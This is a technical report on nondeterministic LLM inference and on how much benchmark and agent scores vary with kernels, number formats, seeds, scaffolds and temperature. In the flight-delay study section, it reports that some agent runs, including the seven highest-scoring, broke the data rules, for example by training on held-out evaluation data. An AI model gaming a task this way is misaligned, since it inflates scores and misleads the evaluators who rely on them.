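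To measure the effect on text, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. There were 80 distinct answers, and the most frequent one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

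The experiment then used batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in a fixed order. For attention, the operation that draws on earlier tokens, a common fast kernel divides the stored tokens evenly among as many cores as it needs, for instance 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts instead. With a size of 256, it divides the same tokens into three parts of 256 and a remainder of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

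Making the output repeatable slowed the engine. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. The Feynman experiment establishes the cause well, because changing only the kernels removed all the variation. It cannot show how much benchmark scores vary, because it used one open-ended prompt and did not score the answers.

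### Different hardware and number formats

Yuan and colleagues measured the scores of four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The researchers ran each model with greedy decoding in 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They repeated this in three number formats, BF16, FP16 and FP32, which keep roughly two, three and seven significant decimal digits.

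The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 competition mathematics problems and MATH500 has 500.

| Model | BF16, AIME'24 | BF16, MATH500 | FP16, AIME'24 | FP16, MATH500 | FP32, AIME'24 | FP32, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
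| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

The widely quoted figure of 9% variation comes from the 9.15 points in the first row. This is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst setups must be larger. The percentage of heads in 30 coin tosses has a standard deviation of 9.1 points, so greedy decoding, though supposedly deterministic, was about as noisy here as tossing a coin to decide whether each answer was right. Much of this variation comes from the small size of AIME'24, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. The standard deviation is also only a rough estimate because it comes from 12 setups. On MATH500, the same model varied by about one point.

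Answer length also varied. For the distilled Qwen model on AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation of answer length on the same problem averaged 9,189 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes short answers, it averaged 211. Researchers who claim to have shortened a model's reasoning could mistake the effect of a hardware change for an improvement.

FP32 removed most of the variation. On MATH500, the distilled Qwen model produced differing texts for 99.6% of problems in BF16, 86% in FP16 and 5.8% in FP32. More variation remained on longer and harder tasks. On the hardest group of LiveCodeBench problems, 24% of the model's answers still differed in FP32.

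Running everything in FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. To save memory, Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one at a time, just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of MATH500 answers diverged. The paper, which NeurIPS lists under its later title *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, recommends FP32 for reporting a single greedy run. If there is enough computing power, it recommends several runs at a temperature above zero instead, reported with average accuracy, average length and error bars.

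Averaging over more attempts also reduces the noise from rounding. At temperature 0.7, the distilled Qwen model's average AIME'24 score in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six setups with 16 attempts per problem, and 0.4 points with 64. With 64 attempts, the FP32 standard deviation was higher, at 0.7 points, so sampling noise was probably larger than any effect of the number format.

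### How often the score changes

The 12 setups show how results may vary when another laboratory repeats an evaluation on different machines. An evaluator who stays on one machine will often see less variation. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, sending the 1,319 GSM8K problems eight at a time, 64 at a time or all at once. With greedy decoding in standard SGLang, the text changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16, respectively. Accuracy moved by at most 0.3 points for either model.

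*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports a similar result for reruns with identical settings. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of greedy GSM8K results switched between right and wrong, about equally in each direction. By the formula for a fixed task set, a switching rate of 2% on 500 tasks would give a run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.45 points, which is negligible for models ten points apart but not for models one point apart. These figures are for short mathematical answers. Agents generate far more text and act on it, so their runs have more opportunities to diverge, and repeated agent runs at temperature 0 do vary more.

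Even on a private server, the same list of questions can be batched differently from one run to the next. According to *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), vLLM sets the amount of memory for stored tokens at start-up, based on how much is free. That amount affects which requests it processes together.

Other engine settings change the order of the additions too. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) switched vLLM between two attention kernels and got different greedy text on 39% to 55% of GSM8K prompts across three models. Reruns of Qwen3-8B with the same kernel differed on only 0.86%. Turning on prefix caching, which reuses earlier calculations when prompts begin with the same text, changed 30% to 52% of outputs. Verma also cites a study in which one reasoning model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five engines with the same weights, prompts, precision and hardware.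 That study traced part of the spread to the engines' different default settings, which cause bias rather than noise.

### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Both engines now offer batch-invariant inference as an option. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a mode, still in beta, that users turn on with an environment variable. The mode supports many recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors, and its developers have verified it on models including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and several Qwen and Llama models. vLLM's older *Reproducibility* page warned that the engine's server could not give repeatable results, because making the scheduling of live requests deterministic was almost impossible. With batch invariance, the schedule can vary without affecting the output.

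SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode, which users select when they start the server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which introduced the mode, reported tests that ran the same prompt in batches of varying size and content. Over 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in a single test, while the deterministic mode produced only one in every test.

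Estimates of the cost vary widely. *BlockLock* (2026) and Xin and colleagues measured the engines' own deterministic modes while developing faster alternatives.

| Measured by | Deterministic software | Test | Time relative to the normal mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Modified vLLM | 1,000 short outputs, one GPU | 1.6 times |
| LMSYS | SGLang | 256 requests of three lengths, one GPU | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
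| *BlockLock* | vLLM | Groups of four requests | More than 2 times |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang | Two larger models, four GPUs, several loads | 1.6 to 6.3 times per output token |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM | Two larger models, four GPUs, several loads | 2.8 to 10.3 times per output token |

The highest ratios come partly from overloaded servers, where a slower engine's queue keeps growing. An evaluator who keeps the load low should expect a smaller slowdown.

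Much of the slowdown is avoidable. The deterministic modes use one conservative kernel for each operation, but Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Numerical results change because the engine switches between kernels, or between settings of one kernel, according to the batch. Their system, Detent, fixes those choices in advance and takes 4% to 17% longer per output token than the standard engine. *BlockLock* keeps the shape of the batch constant, with 5% to 7% overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text at full speed and then checks and corrects only the requests that need to be repeatable.

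All these methods have limits. vLLM's *Reproducibility* promises repeatable results only on the same hardware and engine version. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that batch-invariant kernels still give different results on different types of GPU. Changing the number of GPUs can also change the order of addition. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses this with kernels that keep the order constant. Some engines also compress numbers to eight bits using a scale calculated from the whole batch, and Xin and colleagues point out that batch-invariant inference then needs a different scaling method.

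### Hosted services

Evaluators who use a model through a company's interface cannot choose its kernels. *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, states that hosted services do not offer batch invariance. However, Logital AI, a small vendor, advertises a service that returns identical tokens for the same prompt and seed.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, ran five hosted models on eight tasks, ten times each, with settings that should have made the output deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. That was the worst case among 40 combinations of model and task, so typical variation was smaller.

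Models also differ greatly in how repeatable their output is. Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, repeatedly asked several models to write the same data structure at temperature 0. In Python, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the same file 50 times out of 50, while Mistral Medium wrote 50 different files. All of them passed their tests. In Rust, Mistral Medium again wrote 50 different files, but only 31 compiled, so there the variation affected the result. The experiment used a single programming task, so it doesn't establish a general ranking of the models by repeatability.

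### What a seed does and does not fix

A seed fixes the decoder's random numbers but not the token probabilities. In the earlier example with three tokens, "search" had a probability of 0.5466 at temperature 1. If the seed produces the random number 0.5465, the decoder selects "search". If a different batch lowers the probability to 0.5464, the decoder selects "check" with the same random number. At temperature 0 the decoder draws no random numbers, so the seed does not affect its choice.

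The random numbers can also depend on the batch if several requests share one generator. LMSYS solved this in SGLang by deriving the random numbers from each request's seed. But Xin and colleagues found that seeded outputs in SGLang's deterministic mode still changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top_p. The outputs stayed the same when every request sampled with temperature alone.

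Hosted services offer weaker guarantees of repeatability. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes the seed as a "best effort". OpenAI also supplies a fingerprint that changes when it updates its serving system, but outputs may differ even when the seed, the other settings and the fingerprint all match. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* adds that such variation is "not uncommon" and that longer outputs are generally less repeatable. OpenAI may also be withdrawing the seed option. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user on OpenAI's forum reported that the company had deprecated it in its Chat Completions interface and left it out of its Responses interface.

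A fixed seed can hide the variation an evaluator wants to measure. In deterministic mode, SGLang uses seed 42 unless the user supplies another. Running a question-and-answer benchmark ten times at temperature 1 with that default would produce ten identical runs and an apparent standard deviation of zero. To measure the real spread, the evaluator has to give each attempt at a task its own seed and record it.

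### A repeatable run is still one run

Deterministic inference reproduces the same answer every time, but that answer is only one of those the model might have given and need not be typical. Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K with two versions of Detent's fixed settings, both fully repeatable. One scored 93.48% and the other 94.16%, a difference of nine problems. SGLang's deterministic mode scored 93.63%. The weights and prompts were the same, and there is no reason to regard any of these scores as the model's true accuracy. Reporting only one of them, with a run-to-run standard deviation of zero, would give a false impression of precision.

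Repeatability is more useful for finding the cause of a change. If the engine always gives the same output for the same input, a developer who edits a prompt knows that any difference in the first response comes from the edit. LMSYS recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that deterministic inference should not be the goal, because the variability of a model's outputs is itself important.

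For agents, the guarantee covers only the model's output, and tools and networks can still vary. File times in a directory listing or running times in a test report can differ between runs, and this change in input can lead a deterministic engine to produce a different action. Deterministic mode is also slower, so an agent may run out of time on a task it would otherwise have completed.

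## Repeated runs of the same agent: how far scores move

Rerunning short mathematics problems changed about 2% of the results. To measure how far agents' scores move, Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a total of 60,000 attempts.

The configurations combine three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperatures. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, and DeepSWE-Preview is Qwen3-32B further trained as a coding agent. Devstral-2, with 123 billion parameters, is a larger coding model. One scaffold, nano-agent, is the researchers' own minimal program, which none of the models could have been trained on. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-Preview's developers used it to train their model. Each model ran at the temperature its developers recommend and at 0. The table shows the average score over ten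 runs and the run-to-run standard deviation, in percentage points.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Score | Standard deviation | Score at 0 | Standard deviation at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% | 0.7 | 16.4% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 | 22.3% | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 20.4% | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% | 1.5 | 19.2% | 1.5 |
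| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 1.1 | 63.8% | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% | 1.5 | 35.4% | 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the configuration. For example, Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym at temperature 0.6 scored between 21.4% and 26.4%. Ten draws from a normal distribution span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so these ranges are about as wide as expected from the standard deviations. The range would grow with more runs, so the standard deviation is more useful for planning other evaluations. Bjarnason and colleagues also cite a separate project that found a median standard deviation of 1.2 points on the same benchmark.

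### What temperature and scaffold changed

Scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the recommended temperatures. The standard deviation was the same in two of the six pairs and higher at temperature 0 in the other four. Pooled over all six, it was 1.2 points at the recommended temperatures and 1.5 at temperature 0. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so that increase could be due to chance. But given these data, temperature 0 is unlikely to lower the standard deviation by more than about a tenth.

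Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of attempts at the same task and found the first token at which they differed. For DeepSWE-Preview with nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were tokens 9 and 32. Even at temperature 0, attempts typically diverged within the first 1% of the text, so greedy decoding keeps only a small part of a long attempt the same between runs. An early difference may not change the result, since an agent can solve a task in several ways.

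Setting the temperature to 0 lowered DeepSWE-Preview's average score by 11 points with nano-agent and 15 points with R2E-Gym, far more than the noise. The scores varied no less between runs, so an evaluator who chose temperature 0 for steadier results would have underestimated the model without getting them. Devstral-2's score did not change measurably, but its recommended temperature is 0.2, so lowering it to 0 was a small change.

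Changing the scaffold moved scores even more. Replacing nano-agent with R2E-Gym raised Qwen3-32B's score from 16.4% to 23.9% and lowered Devstral-2's from 63.5% to 34.9%. Devstral-2's lead over DeepSWE-Preview was 32 points with nano-agent but only half a point with R2E-Gym. The study did not isolate the cause, and the scaffolds differ in many ways, including the limit on tool calls per attempt (500 for nano-agent, 100 for R2E-Gym).

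This is strong evidence about how far a benchmark score moves, because it covers whole runs of a widely used benchmark on both private servers and a hosted service. Its main limitation is that all three models are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. The researchers also excluded scaffolds that summarise or shorten the conversation, as many products now do.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

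Two runs can have the same score and succeed on different tasks. DeepSWE-Preview, run with R2E-Gym at temperature 1, had a pass@1 of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) but only 15.5% in all five (pass^5). Devstral-2, run with nano-agent at temperature 0.2, had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

Bjarnason and colleagues take the narrower gaps for Devstral-2 as a sign that stronger models are more consistent. Their own data complicate this. The largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5 in the study, 24.9 points, came from Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym at temperature 0. Its pass@5 there was about 60%, close to what it achieved in a single attempt with nano-agent. With the less suitable scaffold, the model could still solve most of those tasks, but it often failed to. Consistency therefore depended on the combination of model and scaffold.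 (The paper's introduction describes 24.9 points as the largest gap between the best and worst cases, but the gap between pass@5 and pass^5 was already 37.4 points for DeepSWE-Preview with R2E-Gym.)

Microsoft's Thinkingbox benchmark, introduced in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), tests an agent 20 times on each of 507 business workflows in areas such as retail, insurance and banking. The agent has to keep records correct and follow company policy over many turns. LayerLens, which sells evaluation software, reports in its post *The test your agent never took* that the strongest model tested had a pass@1 of 65.36% but passed all 20 attempts on only 25.25% of the workflows.

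LayerLens attributes the drop to errors that accumulate over steps. An agent that gets each of 30 steps right 98% of the time completes all 30 in 54.5% of attempts. This may explain why single attempts fail, but an agent with a 54.5% chance on every workflow would almost never pass any of them 20 times in a row. The reported figures instead imply that success rates varied between workflows. The model solved 128 workflows every time and averaged about 54% on the other 379.

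### Many runs on one task

The benchmark studies record each attempt as a pass or a fail, so they miss differences in quality between successful attempts. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured those differences on their flight-delay task, where each agent improves a prediction program and is scored on the program's AUC. They combined three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two open-weight models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

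The median pairing had a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.0107 in AUC, larger than the spread of 0.0095 between the best and worst pairing averages. This variation came mostly from differences in the quality of the programs the agents wrote. Scoring contributed very little, since retraining the same finished program changed its AUC by only about 0.0002 and the test set of one million flights added an uncertainty of about 0.0005. Yet every run that followed the rules improved on the starting program, so a pass-or-fail test for improvement would have recorded a perfect score with no variation.

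In a further 156 runs, the researchers replaced GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3. The average AUC rose by 0.0091, more than seven times the standard error, so the improvement was real. But a team that ran each model once would still have seen the smaller one score higher 28% of the time. The gain was 0.0152 with the pi scaffold, 0.0067 with Hermes and 0.0055 with OpenCode. The researchers had not decided beforehand which scaffolds to compare, so the larger gain with pi needs confirmation.

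Ten of the first 312 runs, including the seven highest-scoring, broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. Removing them lowered the top score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the averages. An evaluator who picks the best of many runs may therefore be picking one that broke the rules.

With 52 runs per pairing, the study describes the distribution of results much better than ten runs could. However, it covers only one task, and its effect sizes do not carry over to others. Even with the same programs, the run-to-run standard deviation fell to 0.0060 and the spread between pairing averages to 0.0021 when the researchers tested them on flights from a later year.

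Partial-credit scores on long office tasks vary similarly. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 tasks in real web applications for work such as accounting and personnel management. On one task about a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.214 and 0.679 out of 1 in three attempts. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time. The researchers reset the applications before each attempt, so different starting data cannot explain the variation, which they attribute to early decisions. For instance, an agent that uses 50 steps on an unfamiliar form may have too few left to finish the task.

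Shi and colleagues chose these examples to show how large the differences can be. Across four models, taking the best of three attempts raised the average score by about 8 points over a single attempt. Strict scoring, which counts a task as complete only if every check passes, would have hidden much of this variation. Under that rule, the best models completed only 3.8% of tasks, and all three of Sonnet's attempts at the grievance task counted as failures.

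### Which tasks change their result

Most of an agent's task results usually stay the same between runs, even when its score moves. LayerLens compared two runs of Qwen3.7 Max on SWE-bench Verified, which scored 70.6% and 72.8%. Of the 500 tasks, 332 passed both times, 115 failed both times, 21 went from pass to fail, and 32 went from fail to pass. By the simple paired test, the 11-task difference between the runs is 11/√53, or 1.5 standard errors, so chance can explain it. The 53 changed results imply a run-to-run standard deviation of about 1 point, close to the 1.1 that Bjarnason and colleagues measured for Devstral-2 with nano-agent. LayerLens notes that some changes may come from timeouts or unreliable tests.

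Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, took more care to separate the agent's own variation from variation caused by the infrastructure or the grader. They drew 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and had five agents attempt each task five times. They discarded attempts that failed because of the infrastructure, such as when credit ran out or the test environment stopped working. They also ran the grading programs five times on the same saved outputs and got identical verdicts, which rules out the grader as a source of the variation.

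Each result was classed as a pass, partial or fail. The share of tasks whose class changed between runs ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All five agents attempted the same 50 tasks, so a task's stability must depend partly on the agent.

On a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 changed bands on 22. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of its scores was 0.007 for the median task but averaged 0.350 for those 22. It passed 24 tasks at least once in five attempts and 12 of them every time. About 78% of the variance came from differences between tasks and 22% from repeated attempts at the same task.

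Results can vary between runs on a large share of a benchmark's tasks. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, ran GLM-5.1 five times on 16 coding scenarios, each with a neutral and an impolite simulated user. Of the 32 combinations, 15 passed the automated checks every time, one always failed, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. These 16 make up half of the benchmark, although the researchers describe them as a small set of unstable cases. The researchers chose a mid-range model to expose variation, so other models may vary less.

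The main score in AgentLens, a quality index, varied much less than the pass rate on the automated checks. The index averaged 67.28 out of 100 over the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94, while the 16 unstable combinations imply a run-to-run standard deviation of about 6 points for the pass rate. The index is the mean of the pass rate and five steadier ratings by a language model, so a change in the pass rate moves it by only about a sixth as much. Using the index's standard deviation to judge a difference in pass rates would therefore greatly understate the uncertainty.

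| Measured by | Agent and benchmark | Attempts per task | Tasks with differing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerLens | Qwen3.7 Max, SWE-bench Verified | 2 | 11% |
| Sediqin and colleagues | Five agents, Agents' Last Exam | 5 | 18% to 46% |
| Podivilov and colleagues | GLM-5.1, AgentLens | 5 | 50% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Strongest model, Thinkingbox | 20 | At least 42% |

The Thinkingbox entry follows from the two published rates. A workflow that failed at least once in 20 attempts has a success rate of at most 95%, so at least 214 workflows must have succeeded on some attempts and failed on others to reach the overall pass@1.

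These percentages are not directly comparable, because more attempts expose more unstable tasks. A task that an agent solves 90% of the time gives mixed results in 18% of pairs of attempts, 41% of sets of five and 88% of sets of 20. A task that looks stable after five attempts may still fail regularly in use. In these studies, agents solve or fail some tasks dependably, and the noise comes from the rest. The unstable group reliably looks like a small minority only when there are few attempts per task.

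Five attempts also give an unreliable estimate of that group's size. Sediqin and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 in two campaigns under the same configuration. In the first, 22 of 87 tasks changed bands. In the second, which used 50 of those 87 tasks, 23 did, compared with about 13 expected from the first campaign's rate. If the campaigns are treated as independent samples, the rates differ by about 2.4 standard errors, so chance is a possible but weak explanation. The model service or something else may have changed between the campaigns, and repeated runs within one campaign would not reveal such a change.

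### Why recorded passes fall and recorded failures rise

Sediqin and colleagues also compared the repeats with an earlier recorded result for each task. Among tasks that changed bands, recorded passes scored 0.12 to 0.31 lower on average when repeated, depending on the agent, and recorded failures scored 0.27 to 0.67 higher. This could suggest that the recorded passes were lucky and the recorded failures unlucky, which is often true for individual tasks.

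The pattern is an example of regression to the mean. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time. If its recorded attempt was a pass, further attempts will score 0.5 lower on average, and if it was a failure, they will score 0.5 higher. How the researchers selected tasks strengthens the effect. A recorded pass cannot improve, so if its repeats fall into different bands, at least one must be lower. Sediqin and colleagues point out that the recorded band largely determines the direction of the change.

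Across all tasks, the increases and decreases nearly cancelled, leaving an average change of 0.03 or less for every agent. This is consistent with a single run giving an unbiased score for the whole benchmark. A single run is much less reliable for showing which tasks an agent can do. Of the 84 recorded passes on the 50 repeated tasks, 20 were on tasks that did not stay in one band. A company that gives an agent tasks because the agent passed them once should expect a lower success rate on those tasks afterwards.

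### Whether stronger models vary less

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* compares an older model, GPT-4o, with a newer one, GPT-5, using enough attempts to measure this. In October 2025, its researchers ran both models with web search 64 times on each of the 165 questions in the GAIA validation set, which has three levels of difficulty. The paper reports the variance between questions and the ICC, the share of total variance that comes from differences between questions. The last two columns show the variance within questions, calculated from these two figures.

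| GAIA level | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, GPT-5 | ICC, GPT-4o | ICC, GPT-5 | Variance within questions, GPT-4o | Variance within questions, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | 22.7% | 62.3% | 0.561 | 0.774 | 0.078 | 0.054 |
| 2 (86 questions) | 23.2% | 54.2% | 0.662 | 0.745 | 0.061 | 0.064 |
| 3 (26 questions) | 6.6% | 44.2% | 0.304 | 0.629 | 0.043 | 0.094 |

GPT-5 had a higher ICC than GPT-4o at every level, and the researchers conclude that it was more reliable as well as more capable. The variance within questions supports this only at level 1. At level 3, GPT-5's ICC was twice as high, but its results on the same question also varied about twice as much. GPT-4o's results varied less because it almost always failed those questions. Over the whole set, the figures imply a run-to-run standard deviation of about 2 points for both models, even though GPT-5 was more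 than twice as accurate.

The researchers also ran eight agents on 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information from several documents. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 77.3%, and the lowest ICC, 0.496. GPT-4o with web search had an accuracy of 63.5% and an ICC of 0.735. On this test, GPT-5 was also less consistent in absolute terms, with a within-question variance of 0.089, compared with 0.063 for GPT-4o. Some of the variation came from outside the models, because attempts that took longer than two minutes counted as wrong and another language model graded the answers.

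The estimated ICC depends on the number of attempts per question. GPT-4o's ICC at level 3 was 0.428 with two attempts and 0.304 with 64. With so few attempts, chance makes questions look more different in difficulty than they are. The estimates settled after 8 to 16 attempts at levels 1 and 2, and after about 32 at level 3.

More recent models show no clear trend either. Sediqin and colleagues analysed public leaderboard results for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Each agent attempted each task five times, but the researchers excluded a few attempts because of infrastructure faults.

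| Model | Tasks passed in the first run | Tasks with differing results | First-run passes with differing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 of 66 | 27% | 13 of 47 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 of 66 | 42% | 21 of 43 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 of 66 | 30% | 11 of 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 of 66 | 36% | 12 of 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 of 66 | 42% | 11 of 19 |

Opus 5.5 had the highest score and the fewest unstable tasks, but Fable 5.1 scored nearly as high and had as many unstable tasks as the weakest model. Which model is steadier also depends on the benchmark. Opus 5.5 was steadier than its predecessor, Opus 5, on Terminal-Bench but less steady on Agents' Last Exam, where 38% of its tasks changed bands, compared with 22% for Opus 5. Both comparisons cover so few tasks that the confidence intervals overlap. The leaderboard entries may also have used different scaffolds and settings, so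 the Terminal-Bench differences may not be due to the models.

Strong models can still produce very noisy scores. The counts in the table imply a run-to-run standard deviation on Terminal-Bench of about 3 points for Opus 5.5 and 4 points for Fable 5.1. Both are larger than in any of the SWE-bench Verified experiments, mainly because Terminal-Bench has far fewer tasks. The two models' first-run scores differ by 6 points, but the difference between single runs of the two models has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so one run of each could not establish which model is better.

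A more capable agent does not always get steadier scores. Its scores can vary less between runs if it now always solves tasks it used to solve only sometimes, but they can vary more if it now sometimes solves tasks it used to always fail, as happened with GPT-5 on the hardest GAIA questions. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a standard deviation measured on an older model, or on the same model with another scaffold, still applies.

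## Comparisons of temperatures: how the setting changes accuracy itself

An agent's chance of solving a task depends on the temperature, so changing the temperature can change the average score as well as the spread around it. DeepSWE-Preview's average score, for example, was 11 points lower at temperature 0.

Suppose an agent starts a task by choosing among three plans, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% at temperature 1. If the most likely plan fails and the other two work, sampling at temperature 1 solves the task in 60% of attempts, while greedy decoding always chooses the most likely plan and never solves it. If only the most likely plan works, greedy decoding succeeds every time and sampling succeeds in 40% of attempts. Lowering the temperature therefore helps on some tasks and hurts on others, and the change in the benchmark score is the average of these effects.

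*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) measured how temperature affects accuracy on individual questions. It sampled about 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four models and tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Success rates varied with temperature differently for each question, so any single setting for a whole benchmark is a compromise.

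### Why greedy decoding can lower accuracy

Reasoning models sometimes repeat the same text until they run out of tokens. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) sampled 20 answers to each AIME problem at six temperatures from 0 to 1. An answer counted as looping if the same sequence of 30 consecutive units of text (a 30-gram) appeared in it at least 20 times. Looping became less common as the temperature rose. At temperature 0, the distilled Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, the 7-billion-parameter model in 49% and the 32-billion-parameter model in 37%. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, looped in only 4%.

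Pipis and colleagues explain one cause with an artificial path-finding task. In the training examples, the correct step forward occurs 70% of the time and a return to the start 30%. A model that can't learn which of five steps is correct will spread the 70% evenly, giving each step 14%, while the return keeps its 30%. Greedy decoding then goes back to the start every time. With sampling, the model takes the correct step 14% of the time and eventually gets out of the loop.

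A loop can also start when several steps are equally good. A small error in training gives one of them a slightly higher probability, and greedy decoding picks it again whenever a similar choice comes up. Repetition then makes further repetition more likely. A higher temperature helps the model escape the loop but doesn't correct what it learned, so its answers often remain longer than necessary.

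Models loop more often on hard problems. One small model looped in 51% of its greedy answers to the hardest AIME problems and 13% of those to the easiest. Greedy decoding may therefore lower accuracy more on a difficult benchmark than on an easy one.

*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B with its weights compressed to two bits each. Moving from greedy decoding to temperature 0.6 raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0%. It also cut the share of answers that looped from 28.8% to 18.0% and the share that hit the length limit from 26.2% to 13.2%. The smaller Qwen3-8B, compressed in the same way, looped in almost every answer and had an accuracy of 16% to 17% at both settings.

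Greedy decoding can also keep an agent stuck with a poor decision even when it doesn't loop. *Scrouting* (2026) trained an agent to search a code repository and hand over the files needed for a task. On 450 tasks, it found the right files at a rate of 11.0% with greedy decoding and 30.6% at temperature 0.9. At 0.9 it handed over a result in 72% of attempts instead of 21%, though its results were somewhat less complete. An evaluator who tested this agent only at temperature 0 would conclude that it could not find the files, when mostly it failed to hand over a result.

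### Why high temperature can lower accuracy

Raising the temperature gives more probability to tokens that are almost certainly wrong. Suppose that at each position in a 50-token tool call, the correct token has a probability of 99.9% at temperature 1, and 1,000 wrong tokens share the other 0.1% equally. The whole call is correct 95% of the time. At temperature 1.2, the correct token's probability falls to 99.0%, and the whole call is correct only 61% of the time. A top_p of 0.95 would prevent these errors at both temperatures, because the correct token alone passes the threshold and the decoder discards the rest.

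Raising the temperature reduces accuracy most on tasks that require long, exact output. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested the model Phi-4 on converting nested expressions into another form and back. Its accuracy fell from 35.7% at temperature 0 to 30.7% at 0.4 and 13.9% at 1.0. For the most deeply nested expressions it fell from 34.6% to 12.7%, while for simple ones it stayed between 53% and 63%. Accuracy varied far less across five random seeds, with a standard deviation below 1.5 points at every temperature.

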